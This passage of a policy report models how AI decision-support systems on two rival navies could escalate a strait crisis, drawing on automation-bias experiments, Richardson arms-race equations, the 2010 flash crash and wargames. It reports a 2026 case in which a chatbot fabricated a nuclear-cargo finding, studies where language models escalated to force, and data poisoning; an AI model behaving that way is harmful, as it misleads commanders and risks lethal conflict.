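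Perfect detection barely raises the share of alarms that are real. A stricter threshold makes each alarm more believable but misses four times as many hostile contacts, so which version is better depends on how much harm a miss would do. The last row is the most relevant to a crisis. If Red sends ten times as many hostile vessels, half of the alarms are real, even with the same software. Officers who learned to ignore alarms in quiet months would then be ignoring many real ones. Officers who join during the crisis may keep trusting the alarms after Red has withdrawn.

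By contrast, an officer will learn that contacts the software doesn't flag are almost always safe, and will have little reason to look for exceptions. About 378 contacts a day get no alarm, and on average only 0.1 of them is hostile, or one in roughly 3,800. Yet the chance that the software misses at least one hostile contact is nearly 10 percent on any given day and about 64 percent over ten days.

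These calculations assume that errors on different contacts are independent, but real errors come in clusters. If 60 similar fishing boats sail together each day, independent errors would flag about 3 of them a day. Software that classifies them all by the same unusual feature might flag all 60 on one day in twenty and none on the other days. The long-run average is the same, but 60 alarms at once look like an invasion. A model therefore needs a setting for how strongly errors are correlated. Clustered errors also matter to Red, because if a Blue commander raises the force's posture in response to a false alarm, Red's sensors can detect that real change.

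### How officers use the advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its performance justifies. Algorithm aversion is the opposite, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when there is good reason to trust it. Either can lead to deaths. In 2003, failures in the Patriot air defence system's tracking and identification software, along with the crews' established practice of defaulting to the automated settings, contributed to two accidents in which three people died (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*). In 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

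To measure such reliance, Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to tell friendly from enemy aircraft. After five practice rounds, each person completed ten rounds, with 10 or 7 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, a "team member", either an AI or a human analyst, then offered an identification, and the person could switch to it. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

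People with a moderate background in AI relied on it most. They switched after AI advice an estimated 25 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI and 16 percent for those with the most. People who had failed every practice round switched more than 25 percent of the time after AI advice, compared with 18 percent for those with a perfect score. The harder rounds raised switching by about 3.5 percentage points, but they combined less time with worse visibility, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of time pressure.

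Some of the advice was correct, so switching was not always a mistake. In the later study, which looks at mistakes directly, Kahn and colleagues ran the same task with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 of the earlier respondents who were also under 26 and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where the picture held enough information to answer correctly, the cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the civilians in 9.0 percent.

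Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right, so they understate the risk when it is wrong. Using only the trials with wrong advice, and adjusting for age, sex, attitudes to AI and practice scores, the researchers estimated that cadets follow wrong advice 8.3 percent of the time and civilians 18.2 percent. A modeller needs these estimates. The adjustment for practice scores matters because the cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right and the civilians only 52 percent, hardly better than guessing.

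Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. That figure is a poor guide to how often officers would dismiss a real alarm, because it seems to include people who already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change. The 702 civilians each completed five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions included AI advice. Counting every easier round with advice would give about 1,560 trials, close to the 1,592 the researchers analysed. The researchers also caution that people may have kept their answers because they were confident in them rather than because they distrusted the AI.

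The cadets switched in 8.5 percent of cases when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing and in 4.6 percent when told that testing was still under way, while the matched civilians hardly distinguished between the two. A briefing sheet that calls Blue's software "proven" could therefore alter the result of a game, so every team in a comparison should get the same wording.

It is unclear how well the cadets represent a headquarters staff. They were students earning a little course credit, with seconds rather than hours to answer and no lives at stake. The civilians had taken part three years earlier, in 2022. Neither experiment tested whether people overlook something because the software gave no alarm, which is the more likely error in the strait, where 378 contacts a day get none. The adviser was also wrong far more often than a navy would tolerate. A review by Lyell and Coiera,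 which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make more errors of over-reliance when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

### Adding the officer and a second check

The measured rates can still give a model a plausible range. If Blue's officers accepted false alarms as often as the cadets followed wrong advice, they would accept about 1.7 of the 19.9 each day, or 3.6 at the civilians' rate. A team could run the whole model at both values, and would need better data on its own officers only if the two runs differed in how often shooting broke out.

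A second person can greatly reduce these numbers. If that person checks the radar track or photograph behind each alarm and lets through one false alarm in ten, Blue would act on a false alarm about once every six days at the cadets' rate and once every three days at the civilians' rate. If the second person reads only the first officer's summary, the check may remove no false alarms, because the summary repeats the first officer's mistake. The model should therefore record what the second person looks at.

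Checking also loses some real alarms. If each of the two people wrongly dismisses a fifth of the real alarms they see, only about 1.2 of the 2 hostile contacts a day reach the commander. Checking also takes time. At 20 minutes per alarm, the day's 21.8 alarms occupy one person for a little over seven hours, which is a normal shift. At 90 minutes they would take almost 33 hours, so that person would have to skip some or hurry. A cluster of 60 alarms would be too many for one person even at 20 minutes each. Deriving time pressure from the workload is better than setting it by hand, because acceptance rates will then worsen as the crisis does.

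Over-reliance sometimes comes from the rules rather than the officer. Kahn and colleagues note that a procedure can require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. A 60-second cancellation window has much the same effect when a proper check takes 20 minutes, because even a sceptical officer can only guess or cancel everything.

### The Chinese ship incident of 2026

The false report about a Chinese ship that Lillis and Cohen revealed for CNN involved nearly every link in the chain. During the war with Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the cargo manifest of the ship, which was in the Middle East. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted communications and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding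 into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

The military began preparing to intercept the ship. Shortly before the planned boarding, officials looked more closely at the report, discovered that AI had helped produce it and found the mistake. They called off the operation, and the ship sailed on, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

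All of this comes from sources CNN did not name. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that there were four. The extent of the preparations is less certain, because reports differ on how many sources described them. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* attributes the details about the armed boarding party and the aircraft already in the air to two of the sources, whereas Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* attributes them to all four. The claim that the report "almost started a war" is one source's judgement. A defence official later neither confirmed nor denied the story, telling The Daily Beast for *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* that the department verifies intelligence rigorously and does not comment on specific reports.

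CNN could not establish what the cargo really was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. It is also unclear who assembled the data. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that the analyst fed the chatbot a mix of secret and public information, while Ynet describes the system drawing on intercepts in government databases. A model would treat these accounts differently, because a person chooses what the software sees in the first, while the software's own access determines it in the second.

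In either version, one chatbot both combined the data and classified the cargo. A reader who saw only its conclusion could not tell whether it had matched the wrong records or misread the right ones. Giving the two links independent error rates would misrepresent such a tool, because a mistake in combining the data would carry over into the classification. A model of a chatbot adviser should therefore be able to merge the two links.

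The second use of AI added no reported errors, but it changed how the finding looked. Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune* explains that military officials are used to trusting documents in that format. In a simulation, the rate at which officers accept claims should therefore depend on how the claims are presented. To use invented figures, officers might accept 20 percent of false claims in a chatbot's answer but 80 percent of those in a standard report. The model also needs a setting for whether a label such as "AI-generated, not checked against the manifest" stays attached when someone forwards the finding.

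People were involved at every stage. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, stresses that the chatbot misled the military under direct human supervision. Requiring human approval would therefore not have been enough by itself. The outcome depended on whether and when anyone checked the source. If three readers each had an independent 50 percent chance of checking it, a false report would get past all three one time in eight. But if each reader assumed that an earlier one had checked, it might get past them nearly every time. The real chance is unknown because, as TechRadar's *It almost started a war* points out, no public account shows which checks took place before the report reached the people preparing the boarding.

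Preparing the aircraft, team and plan for the boarding took long enough for somebody to reread the report while the order could still be recalled. The relevant setting in the simulation is the time between an order and the last moment it can be recalled, which will differ for each kind of move in the strait.

It is harder to say why the analyst trusted the chatbot. Știrile ProTV reports that several of CNN's sources said younger analysts are used to these tools and more likely to trust them without enough questioning, and that some officials blamed pressure to produce intelligence faster. Being used to a tool is different from understanding it, so the West Point cadets, who were about 22, do not necessarily contradict the point about youth. When Horowitz and Kahn looked only at how much people had heard or read about AI, switching rose from 19 percent among the least familiar to a peak of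 29 percent, and was still 22 percent among the most familiar. A model should therefore make an analyst's trust depend on training and workload rather than on age.

This incident isn't enough to estimate how often such errors occur. One source told CNN that similar fabrications had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence agencies, but nobody has published how many reports analysts wrote with AI in the same period, or how many false ones went unnoticed. The builder of the strait model would have to try a range of rates, perhaps from one false report in 10,000 to one in 100, and see at what rate Blue starts sending boarding parties to harmless ships.

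## Connecting the two systems: how each one's output becomes the other's input

If a false report leads Blue to board a harmless ship in the strait, Red's commanders will see the armed boarding but not the report that prompted it. Their software will process the boarding like any other Blue action, and from then on Blue's mistake will be part of the information that Red's headquarters works from.

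### How the loop closes

The two decision-support systems are linked only by what each side's ships and aircraft do within range of the other side's sensors. Suppose that on Monday Blue's software mislabels a fishing fleet as militia and recommends level 2. Blue's commander agrees and sends two more ships. Red's sensors detect them, and Red's software, which has no record of Blue's false alarm, estimates that Blue is preparing to block the strait. It recommends level 3, and Red's commander sends patrol boats to meet the Blue ships. On Tuesday Blue's sensors detect the patrol boats, and Blue's software reports that the militia now has an escort.

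By then the original error is hard to find. An officer who checked Monday's alarm against a photograph would have seen fishing boats. The same check on Tuesday shows real Red patrol boats, so the officer approves the next step. The two headquarters will also disagree about who started the crisis. Blue's log shows a response to a militia threat, while Red's log shows Blue sending ships on a quiet day for no reason.

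### The simplest model of mutual reaction

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who served in an ambulance unit during the First World War, described arms races as a loop of this kind. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, explains its three parts. Each country arms in response to the other's weapons, holds back because its own weapons are a burden, and has some constant level of grievance:

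change in Blue's arms = reaction × Red's arms − restraint × Blue's arms + grievance

Richardson's version runs continuously, but it also works in steps, a form that Zinnes, Gillespie and Tahim, in *The Richardson Arms Race Model*, teach to undergraduates. If the restraint and the grievance both equal 1, each side sets its posture afresh every day by a simple rule:

x(t+1) = a·y(t) + 1

y(t+1) = b·x(t) + 1

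Here x(t) is Blue's posture level on day t and y(t) is Red's. Both start at 0. Blue's reaction coefficient, a, is the number of levels Blue adds for each level it sees in Red, and b is Red's. The 1 at the end is the level each side would adopt even if the other stayed at 0.

Whether the postures settle depends on the product ab, called the loop gain. If a false alarm puts Blue one level higher today, Red will be b levels higher tomorrow, and Blue will be ab levels higher the day after. Each trip around the loop shrinks the disturbance until it disappears if ab is below 1, and enlarges it if ab is above 1. At exactly 1 the disturbance never fades, and with a = b = 1 both sides climb one level a day and reach level 10 on day 10.

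The same reasoning gives the level at which a stable loop settles. Substituting Red's rule into Blue's gives x(t+2) = ab·x(t) + a + 1. Once Blue's level has stopped changing, x is the same on both sides of the equation, so:

x* = (1 + a) ÷ (1 − ab)

y* = (1 + b) ÷ (1 − ab)

### Two systems that pass their tests separately

Compare a pair of sides with coefficients of 0.8 and a pair with coefficients of 1.1. Within each pair, Blue and Red follow the same path:

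| Day | Both coefficients 0.8 (loop gain 0.64) | Both coefficients 1.1 (loop gain 1.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 3.4 | 6.1 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 7.7 |
| 7 | 4.0 | 9.5 |
| 8 | 4.2 | 11.4 |
| Eventually | 5.0 | No limit |

The cautious pair settles at level 5, between close following and water cannon. The other pair passes level 10 on day 8, so the two sides are shooting at each other. Yet on day 2 the pairs are only 0.3 levels apart, so an observer could easily mistake one for the other.

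Testing either system alone would not reveal the runaway climb. Suppose Blue's testers use a scripted Red that stays at level 1. Blue's software recommends 1.1 × 1 + 1 = 2.1 and stays there throughout the test. Red's testers get the same result with a scripted Blue. The climb is emergent behaviour, meaning that nobody designed it into either system and it appears only when the two interact.

Blue can still learn something useful from scripts. If a second script holds Red at level 2, Blue's software recommends 3.2, so each extra Red level adds 1.1 to Blue's posture. With that coefficient, the loop gain stays below 1 only if Red's coefficient is below about 0.91. Blue cannot measure Red's coefficient, but its intelligence officers now know to estimate it.

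A change on one side can also destabilize a stable loop. Suppose Blue has a high coefficient of 1.4 and Red a low one of 0.5. The loop gain is 0.7, and Blue settles at level 8 and Red at level 5. Red then installs an update that raises its coefficient to 0.8. This is still modest, the same as in the cautious pair, but it raises the loop gain to 1.12. Red moves to 7.4 the next day, and Blue passes level 10 the day after that. Blue's software and staff have not changed, and Blue may not know about the update. The Pentagon's aim of fielding new commercial models within 30 days of release would give America's rivals the same problem every few months.

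Two booksellers ran a loop like this by accident in 2011. The biologist Michael Eisen tracked their prices, and his account is in the AI Incident Database's *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011). Once a day, one seller's program set its price for an out-of-print textbook at 0.9983 times the other's, to undercut it slightly. The other seller's program then set its price at 1.270589 times the first. Eisen guessed that this seller did not own the book and needed the margin to buy a copy if somebody ordered one. Multiplying the two numbers gives about 1.27, so both prices rose 27 percent a day. At that rate, a $135 book would take about 51 days to reach $23.7 million, the price at which somebody noticed. A tester who ran the first program against a fixed price would have found nothing wrong, because it would have undercut that price as intended.

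### A stable loop can still be dangerous

A loop gain below 1 guarantees that the postures settle, but not at what level. Suppose Red's coefficient is 1.1 and Blue cuts its own from 1.1 to 0.85. The loop gain falls to 0.935, which is stable, but the formula has Blue settling at 28.5 and Red at 32.3, well above the scale's maximum of 10. Red passes level 10 on day 12, and shooting starts four days later than it would have without Blue's cut.

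To hold itself at level 5 against that Red, Blue has to cut its coefficient to about 0.615:

(1 + a) ÷ (1 − 1.1a) = 5, so 6.5a = 4 and a ≈ 0.615

Red then settles at 6.5. Blue can stop the escalation without Red's cooperation, but it must react little more than half as strongly as before to each Red level and accept that Red's posture will stay above its own. A government that has promised to defend the strait may find that hard to explain at home.

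| Blue's coefficient | Red's coefficient | Loop gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | Both settle at 5 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.21 | Both pass 10 on day 8 |
| 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.70 | Blue settles at 8, Red at 5 |
| 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.12 | The levels grow without limit |
| 0.85 | 1.1 | 0.94 | Stable on paper, but Red passes 10 on day 12 |
| 0.615 | 1.1 | 0.68 | Blue settles at 5, Red at 6.5 |

### What a human pause changes

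These equations don't depend on how long a round lasts. Suppose both coefficients are 1.1 and two automated systems complete a round every minute. They pass level 10 after eight minutes. If an officer on each side must approve every recommendation, always does, and this stretches each round to an hour, they go through the same levels and pass level 10 after eight hours. The approvals slow the crisis but leave the loop gain at 1.21.

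The extra hours help only if people use them to respond differently. Suppose after the fourth round, at level 4.6, the two commanders talk by phone and each decides to react less, which lowers both coefficients to 0.8. The postures then rise slowly and level off at 5. A simulation should record how often officers change a recommendation as well as how long they spend on it.

### How far to trust the equations

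Richardson's model has a weak record even with arms races. Smith finds limited evidence that stable equations of this type describe how countries' military spending interacts. India and Pakistan seemed to fit from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern broke down at about the time both became nuclear powers. Nor do two rising curves prove that a loop exists. Smith points out that each country may be arming for domestic reasons, or both may be responding to a third. In a simulation, unlike in a real crisis, researchers can find out whether a loop exists by holding Red's posture fixed and seeing whether Blue's still rises.

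The equations may suit software better than they suit governments. Richardson called them a description of "what people would do if they did not stop to think", which fits a program that applies a fixed rule. But the coefficients of 0.8 and 1.1 are invented. The model shows which quantities matter and how they combine, but it doesn't estimate how likely a real crisis is to escalate out of control.

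The model also has only two players. Smith notes that three countries can be unstable together even if every pair of them is stable. For example, if each side adds 0.6 levels for every level it sees in each opponent, any two sides settle at 2.5. With three sides, each adds 1.2 levels when both opponents rise by one, so all three climb without limit. A treaty ally that sends its own AI-advised squadron to the strait could have this effect.

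### Thresholds, delays and misread signals

Real software often ignores small changes. Suppose both coefficients are 1.1 but neither side reacts until the other reaches level 2. Both stay at level 1 indefinitely, and years of patrol records would suggest that the two systems are stable together. Then a false alarm lifts Blue to level 2 for a single day. Red responds with 3.2, Blue responds with 4.5, and six days after the alarm Blue passes level 10. Measurements from quiet periods can therefore badly understate how strongly the systems will react in a crisis.

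Delay alone doesn't destabilize the simple model, because a side that responds to what its opponent did three days ago just takes longer to reach the same level. But Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, examined a version of Richardson's continuous model in which each country also responds late to its own level of arms. They proved that this version becomes unstable once the delay passes a critical length, and that an earlier analysis had set this limit three times too high.

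For the cautious pair, with a reaction of 0.8 and a restraint of 1, their formula gives a critical delay of about 0.87 days, or 21 hours. With a longer delay, any small difference between the two sides grows into widening swings around level 5, because each side keeps correcting a posture it no longer has. This kind of delay fits the slow purchase of weapons better than a naval headquarters, which usually knows where its own ships are. But if recalled ships take a day to leave and the staff go on planning from yesterday's positions, similar swings could occur. A human pause that holds up orders to withdraw as well as to advance could then make a crisis worse.

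Software may also recognise threats more readily than attempts to de-escalate. In 2020 RAND judged that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals in a crisis, especially signals of de-escalation. Suppose the cautious pair has settled at 5 and a false alarm lifts Blue to 7 for a day. Normally Red rises to 6.6 and both then drift back to 5. But if neither system ever recommends a lower posture, Blue stays at 7 and Red at 6.6. A second alarm of the same size puts Blue at 9 and a third puts it at 11. Most alarms in the strait are false, so three false ones would soon occur. A team that checked only the loop gain would have called the pair stable, because it was just 0.64 throughout.

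### Deception between the systems

The errors described so far are unintentional, but in a real crisis each side also has reasons to corrupt the other's data. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who writes about autonomous weapons, lists some of the methods in ChinaTalk's *AI and the Future of War*. They include data poisoning, which plants misleading examples in a system's training data, and adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model mislabel them. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) reports that recent Chinese wargames have prepared for battles in which the two sides' AIs distort each other's picture of reality.

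Deception can backfire. Suppose Blue tries to deter Red with decoys and false transponder signals that make its posture look two levels higher than it is. With both coefficients at 0.8, Red reacts to the apparent posture, Blue reacts to Red, and the sides settle at 8.6 for Blue and 9.4 for Red instead of 5 each. At that point Red is firing warning shots, and Blue has had to send real ships to match Red's response to the deception.

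Hiding two levels has the opposite effect. Blue settles at 1.4 and Red at 0.6, so concealment calms this crisis for as long as it works. If Red finds the hidden ships, its software registers a sudden rise of two levels, and its commanders learn that Blue has been deceiving them. They might well react more strongly from then on. A simulation that includes deception therefore needs rules for discovery and for how it changes the victim's reaction coefficient.

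### Errors that both systems share

Rivals that build their systems separately can still end up with similar faults. AI Frontiers notes that the civilian language models entering military use were trained largely on the open internet. If that material usually treats a switched-off transponder as preparation for an attack, both systems may do the same.

Suppose both coefficients are 0.8 and each system always reads its opponent as either one level too high or one level too low, with equal chances. If both read too high, the sides settle at 9, the level of warning shots. If both read too low, they settle at 1. If one reads high and the other low, the errors nearly cancel, and the sides settle at about 5.4 and 4.6. A pair therefore ends up at 9 a quarter of the time if the errors are independent, and half the time if both systems have the same bias.

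A team that uses one language model for both sides is always in that last situation. The team would see crises turn out very tense or very calm, but would never see the partial cancelling that different systems might produce.

Some evidence suggests that language models share a tendency to escalate. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reviews one study that found escalation in all five models it tested, and another that found catastrophic behaviour across twelve newer ones. Similar training data could explain this, as could similar instructions from the researchers or scenarios that would push almost any player towards force. Whether American and Chinese military systems share errors is unknown, so designers should run a simulation both with and without a common bias.

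### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, trading programs drove American share prices down and back up in little more than half an hour. Writers on military AI cite this "flash crash" more than any other event because its causes are unusually well documented. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes at length from the official account by the two federal market regulators and adds an analysis of every trade in the market where the crash began.

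Investors were already nervous that day about economic news from Europe. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The program was set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, so it would sell twice as fast if other people traded twice as much.

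High-frequency traders, firms whose software buys and resells very quickly and avoids holding much, took many of the contracts but could not hold them for long. Over four days, these firms and the market's other short-term intermediaries never held more than 6,000 contracts combined. Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. Between 2:41 and 2:44, the futures lost about 3 percent.

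The high-frequency traders then began passing the same contracts back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. This reselling counted as trading volume and so raised the fund's selling target just as real buyers were disappearing. By 2:45 the fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and buy orders had fallen to less than 1 percent of their morning level.

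At 2:45:28 the price dropped 12.75 points in about half a second, according to the exchange's written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee (2010). The drop triggered an automatic five-second pause, during which traders could enter, change or cancel orders but not trade. The market then reopened with an auction like the one that starts each day, and prices steadied and began to recover. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credits the pause with giving buyers time to return.

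The pause did not cover individual shares, and some kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at least 60 percent away from the securities' starting prices. By 3:08 most prices were back to normal.

Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders bought and sold in response to prices in the same way during the crash as on the three previous days. The traders' software followed its usual rules in a market that one enormous sale had made very unusual. Bart Chilton, a commissioner at one of the two regulators, concluded in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit".

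### From flash crash to flash war

Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, apply the lesson to armed drones. In their scenario, two rivals' swarms are close together in a crisis. Each must react to signs of attack within a split second or risk destruction, so its software is authorized to fire. One swarm misidentifies sunlight glinting on metal as a rocket flame and counter-attacks, and the other responds. Nobody could have tested the two swarms together beforehand, and people are too slow to intervene. Each side leaves people out of the decision because it expects to lose if it waits for human approval and its rival does not. Scharre has made the same case to 80,000 Hours, though he thinks it might take several decades for large-scale combat to become too fast for humans to control.

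The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* extends the argument to decision-support systems. It contends that commanders with only minutes to respond may defer to the software, so that human involvement delays escalation without preventing it. It also describes high-frequency trading programs as the main cause of the 2010 crash, a stronger claim than the trading records support. The fund's decision to sell so much so quickly, without regard to price, was at least as important.

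The flash-war argument combines two claims that a simulation should test separately. The first is that ordinary reactions can reinforce each other until they spiral out of control, which depends on the loop gain. The second is that this will happen too fast for people to stop it, which depends on the length of a round. The speed claim is weak for ships in a strait. But reactions can reinforce each other slowly too, as when the price of the fly book rose for weeks at one or two steps a day.

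#### Circuit breakers

The crash ended quickly because an exchange could stop everyone trading at once. Scharre wrote in an article summarised by CNAS (2018) that nobody has that authority in war, and Altmann and Sauer make the same point about international politics. This difference makes the military case more worrying. Losses such as a sunk patrol boat are also harder to undo than a trade made at an absurd price, which an exchange can cancel.

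The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes to create the missing safeguard by treaty. Governments would agree on a measure of escalation, based on factors such as the number of combatants and the types of weapon in use. If that measure rose too fast, every side's AI systems would pause or scale back offensive action but continue surveillance. The Center concedes that an aggressor might take what it wanted while staying below the trigger, and that defenders might suffer short-term defeats. Each side would also have to trust its rivals' software to comply during a crisis, when trust is lowest.

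Blue could install its own breaker without a treaty. Suppose both coefficients are 1.1, but Blue's software may not recommend anything above level 5 unless a senior commander lifts the limit. Red then stops at 6.5, because in the model it responds only to Blue's posture, which has stopped rising. A real Red that discovered the limit could exploit it, so a team should test the breaker against a Red that knows about it as well as one that does not.

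#### People in charge of the decision

Another objection is that trading programs acted on their own, whereas commanders and political leaders decide whether to use force. CSIS considers any senior leader unlikely to let an algorithm make every decision in a crisis. AI Frontiers argues that leaders will never give up the decision to use nuclear weapons, because neither elected politicians nor autocrats readily surrender power.

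People have broken such loops before. In September 1983, a new Soviet warning system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a real attack would involve far more than five, and the ground radar stations he called had detected nothing. He reported a malfunction. Defense One (2015) calls a person in this position a "human circuit breaker".

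Petrov was useful because he had a reason to doubt the system and a separate source to check it against. An officer in the strait who sees only the software's summary has neither. War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, argues that overloaded decision-makers will bundle decisions and defer too much to AI, keeping at best an illusion of control. Human control alone also does not keep a loop gain below 1, since Richardson built his equations to describe human governments before 1914. Having humans make nuclear decisions is valuable, but it does not address how two headquarters reach the point of considering them.

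#### Better information

The most hopeful objection is that AI could calm a crisis by giving each side more information about the other. In its report on the 2023 games, CSIS argued that warnings about flash wars rested on untested hypotheses and often ignored this possibility. Players also pointed out that wars are rare, so software trained on past events should usually produce a more ordinary explanation for a rival's behaviour. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* predicts that the effect will vary, since better systems may make accidents less likely in some cases and cause overconfidence in others.

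In the strait model, better information fixes only some problems. When both sides have coefficients of 0.8 and read each other one level too high, accurate sensors and software would bring them down from level 9 to level 5. But the pair with coefficients of 1.1 passed level 10 on day 8 even though each side knew the other's posture exactly. They needed to react less strongly to the facts, and information about intentions might have that effect if it persuaded Blue that Red's extra ships were only a response to Blue's.

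Gathering information can also add to the feedback loop. Players in the CSIS game wanted to send more surveillance aircraft and other sensors to the disputed area, but some worried that the rival's AI would interpret them as preparations to attack. On the scale used in the strait, sending extra aircraft counts as level 2, whatever their purpose. A simulation that gives both sides perfect information without requiring them to send sensors would leave out this risk, so Blue's surveillance flights should appear in the data that Red's software receives.

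## Results from games with human players

The strait model uses invented reaction coefficients. Games with experienced players are one way to find out how people behave when a crisis involves AI, and research institutes have published several since 2020. The AI in these games ranges from a weapon on the players' own ships to an entire enemy government, so each game covers a different part of the problem.

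### Autonomy settings as signals

RAND, an American research organisation, published one of the first of these games in 2020. It was set in a future East Asia where China was the dominant power, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to counterbalance it, and every country had AI and autonomous systems. Yuna Wong, who led the study, recalls in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that her team asked whether making decisions at machine speed could cause a crisis to escalate just as fast.

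RAND reports that the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in this game. Players also gave their systems more or less autonomy to signal resolve and commitment to the other side. Strategists have long described a similar tactic in the game of chicken, in which one driver throws his steering wheel out of the window so that the other knows he can't swerve. Keating (2026), in *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, recounts a military version that Michael Horowitz imagined in 2019, in which Kennedy programs a system during the Cuban Missile Crisis to fire on any Soviet ship that tries to run the blockade. Moscow might believe that threat more readily than one that still depended on Kennedy's order, but Kennedy would have to trust the system to handle every ambiguous case.

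Giving up control can make an opponent back down only if the opponent can see it happen, as when a driver in a game of chicken throws out the steering wheel. Blue can announce that its software will now act unless stopped, but this setting is a line in a configuration file that Red can't check and Blue can quietly change back. Red may not learn that the announcement was true until Blue's system fires.

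If players treat settings as signals, the settings will change during the crisis, probably on both sides at once. That affects the risk even if neither side uses the freer setting more often overall. In the strait example, the invented shooting rates were 5 percent when neither side used the freer setting, 10 percent when one did and 30 percent when both did. If each side independently uses that setting in half of all crises, the average rate is (5 + 10 + 10 + 30) ÷ 4, or about 14 percent. If each side loosens its setting whenever the other does, both use the freer setting in half the crises and neither does in the other half, so the average rises to 17.5 percent. A designer can capture this by letting players choose their settings, but then can't cleanly compare the settings' effects, because players who loosen the controls may have been readier to shoot anyway.

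RAND also concluded that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones. Extra ships sent to the strait might therefore deter less if they had no crews, although sending either kind is level 2 on the posture scale.

RAND calls the study exploratory, and a game about machine speed gives its players every reason to pay attention to speed.

### Facing a rival whose AI is unknown

CSIS ran a more controlled study in early 2023, with 29 players who each had at least ten years of national security experience. They played Green, which had to protect its ally Orange from Purple. CSIS randomly assigned them to two groups whose briefings differed in one item. The first group received an intelligence estimate of how far Purple had built AI into its military and government. For the second, Purple's AI capability was unknown. Nobody received advice from AI software, so the game tested how beliefs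 about a rival's AI affect human decisions.

In the first round, a tense dispute without fighting, each player picked 3 responses from a menu of 24 that covered diplomacy, information, military force and economic pressure. More than 60 percent of players in each group combined several of these types, and the groups did not differ significantly in the kind or average strength of their responses. However, on a strength scale from 1 to 6, players who knew about Purple's AI chose the mildest level 10 times, compared with 4 times in the other group. Players who didn't know chose level 3 more often, 23 times compared with 14, because they wanted to probe what Purple could do.

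CSIS takes this as a hint that knowledge of a rival's AI could change how crises escalate, and the evidence is no stronger than that. The percentages CSIS gives imply about 39 choices in each group. If the choices had all been independent, chance would produce a gap like 23 of 39 against 14 of 39 roughly 4 percent of the time. Chance is a likelier explanation than that figure suggests, because each player made three of the choices and a researcher who looks at six levels after the game has several chances to find a striking gap.

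In the second round, Purple fired about 40 cruise missiles at an Orange airfield and naval base, and half got through. Four of Green's military advisers died. Players then chose a military response and which part of Purple's military network to hit. Those who knew about Purple's AI talked about attacking or deceiving the systems that support its leaders' decisions, to slow the crisis. Those who didn't know preferred to destroy weapons, because they could at least be sure what a weapon did. The difference was again not statistically significant.

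Some players in the second group worried that cutting Purple's communications would make a bad algorithm worse, because it would keep giving advice based on old data. The strait model can include this risk. If Blue jams Red's sensors while Blue's posture is at 7 and then lowers its posture to 3, Red's software will keep recommending a response to 7.

The one significant difference came in the third round. By then Purple had struck Orange's leaders, Green's early-warning radars and the bases of Green's bombers, and was threatening to use nuclear weapons. Players who knew about Purple's AI responded with limited strikes, while those who didn't know chose stronger conventional attacks and argued that Green had to escalate to end the war. If this result holds up, keeping military software secret makes a rival respond more forcefully, a risk that planners may overlook.

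The apparent effect of AI knowledge may be a false positive, because CSIS made at least six comparisons between the groups. If AI knowledge had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false positive in six comparisons at the 5 percent significance level would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 percent.

#### What 29 players can detect

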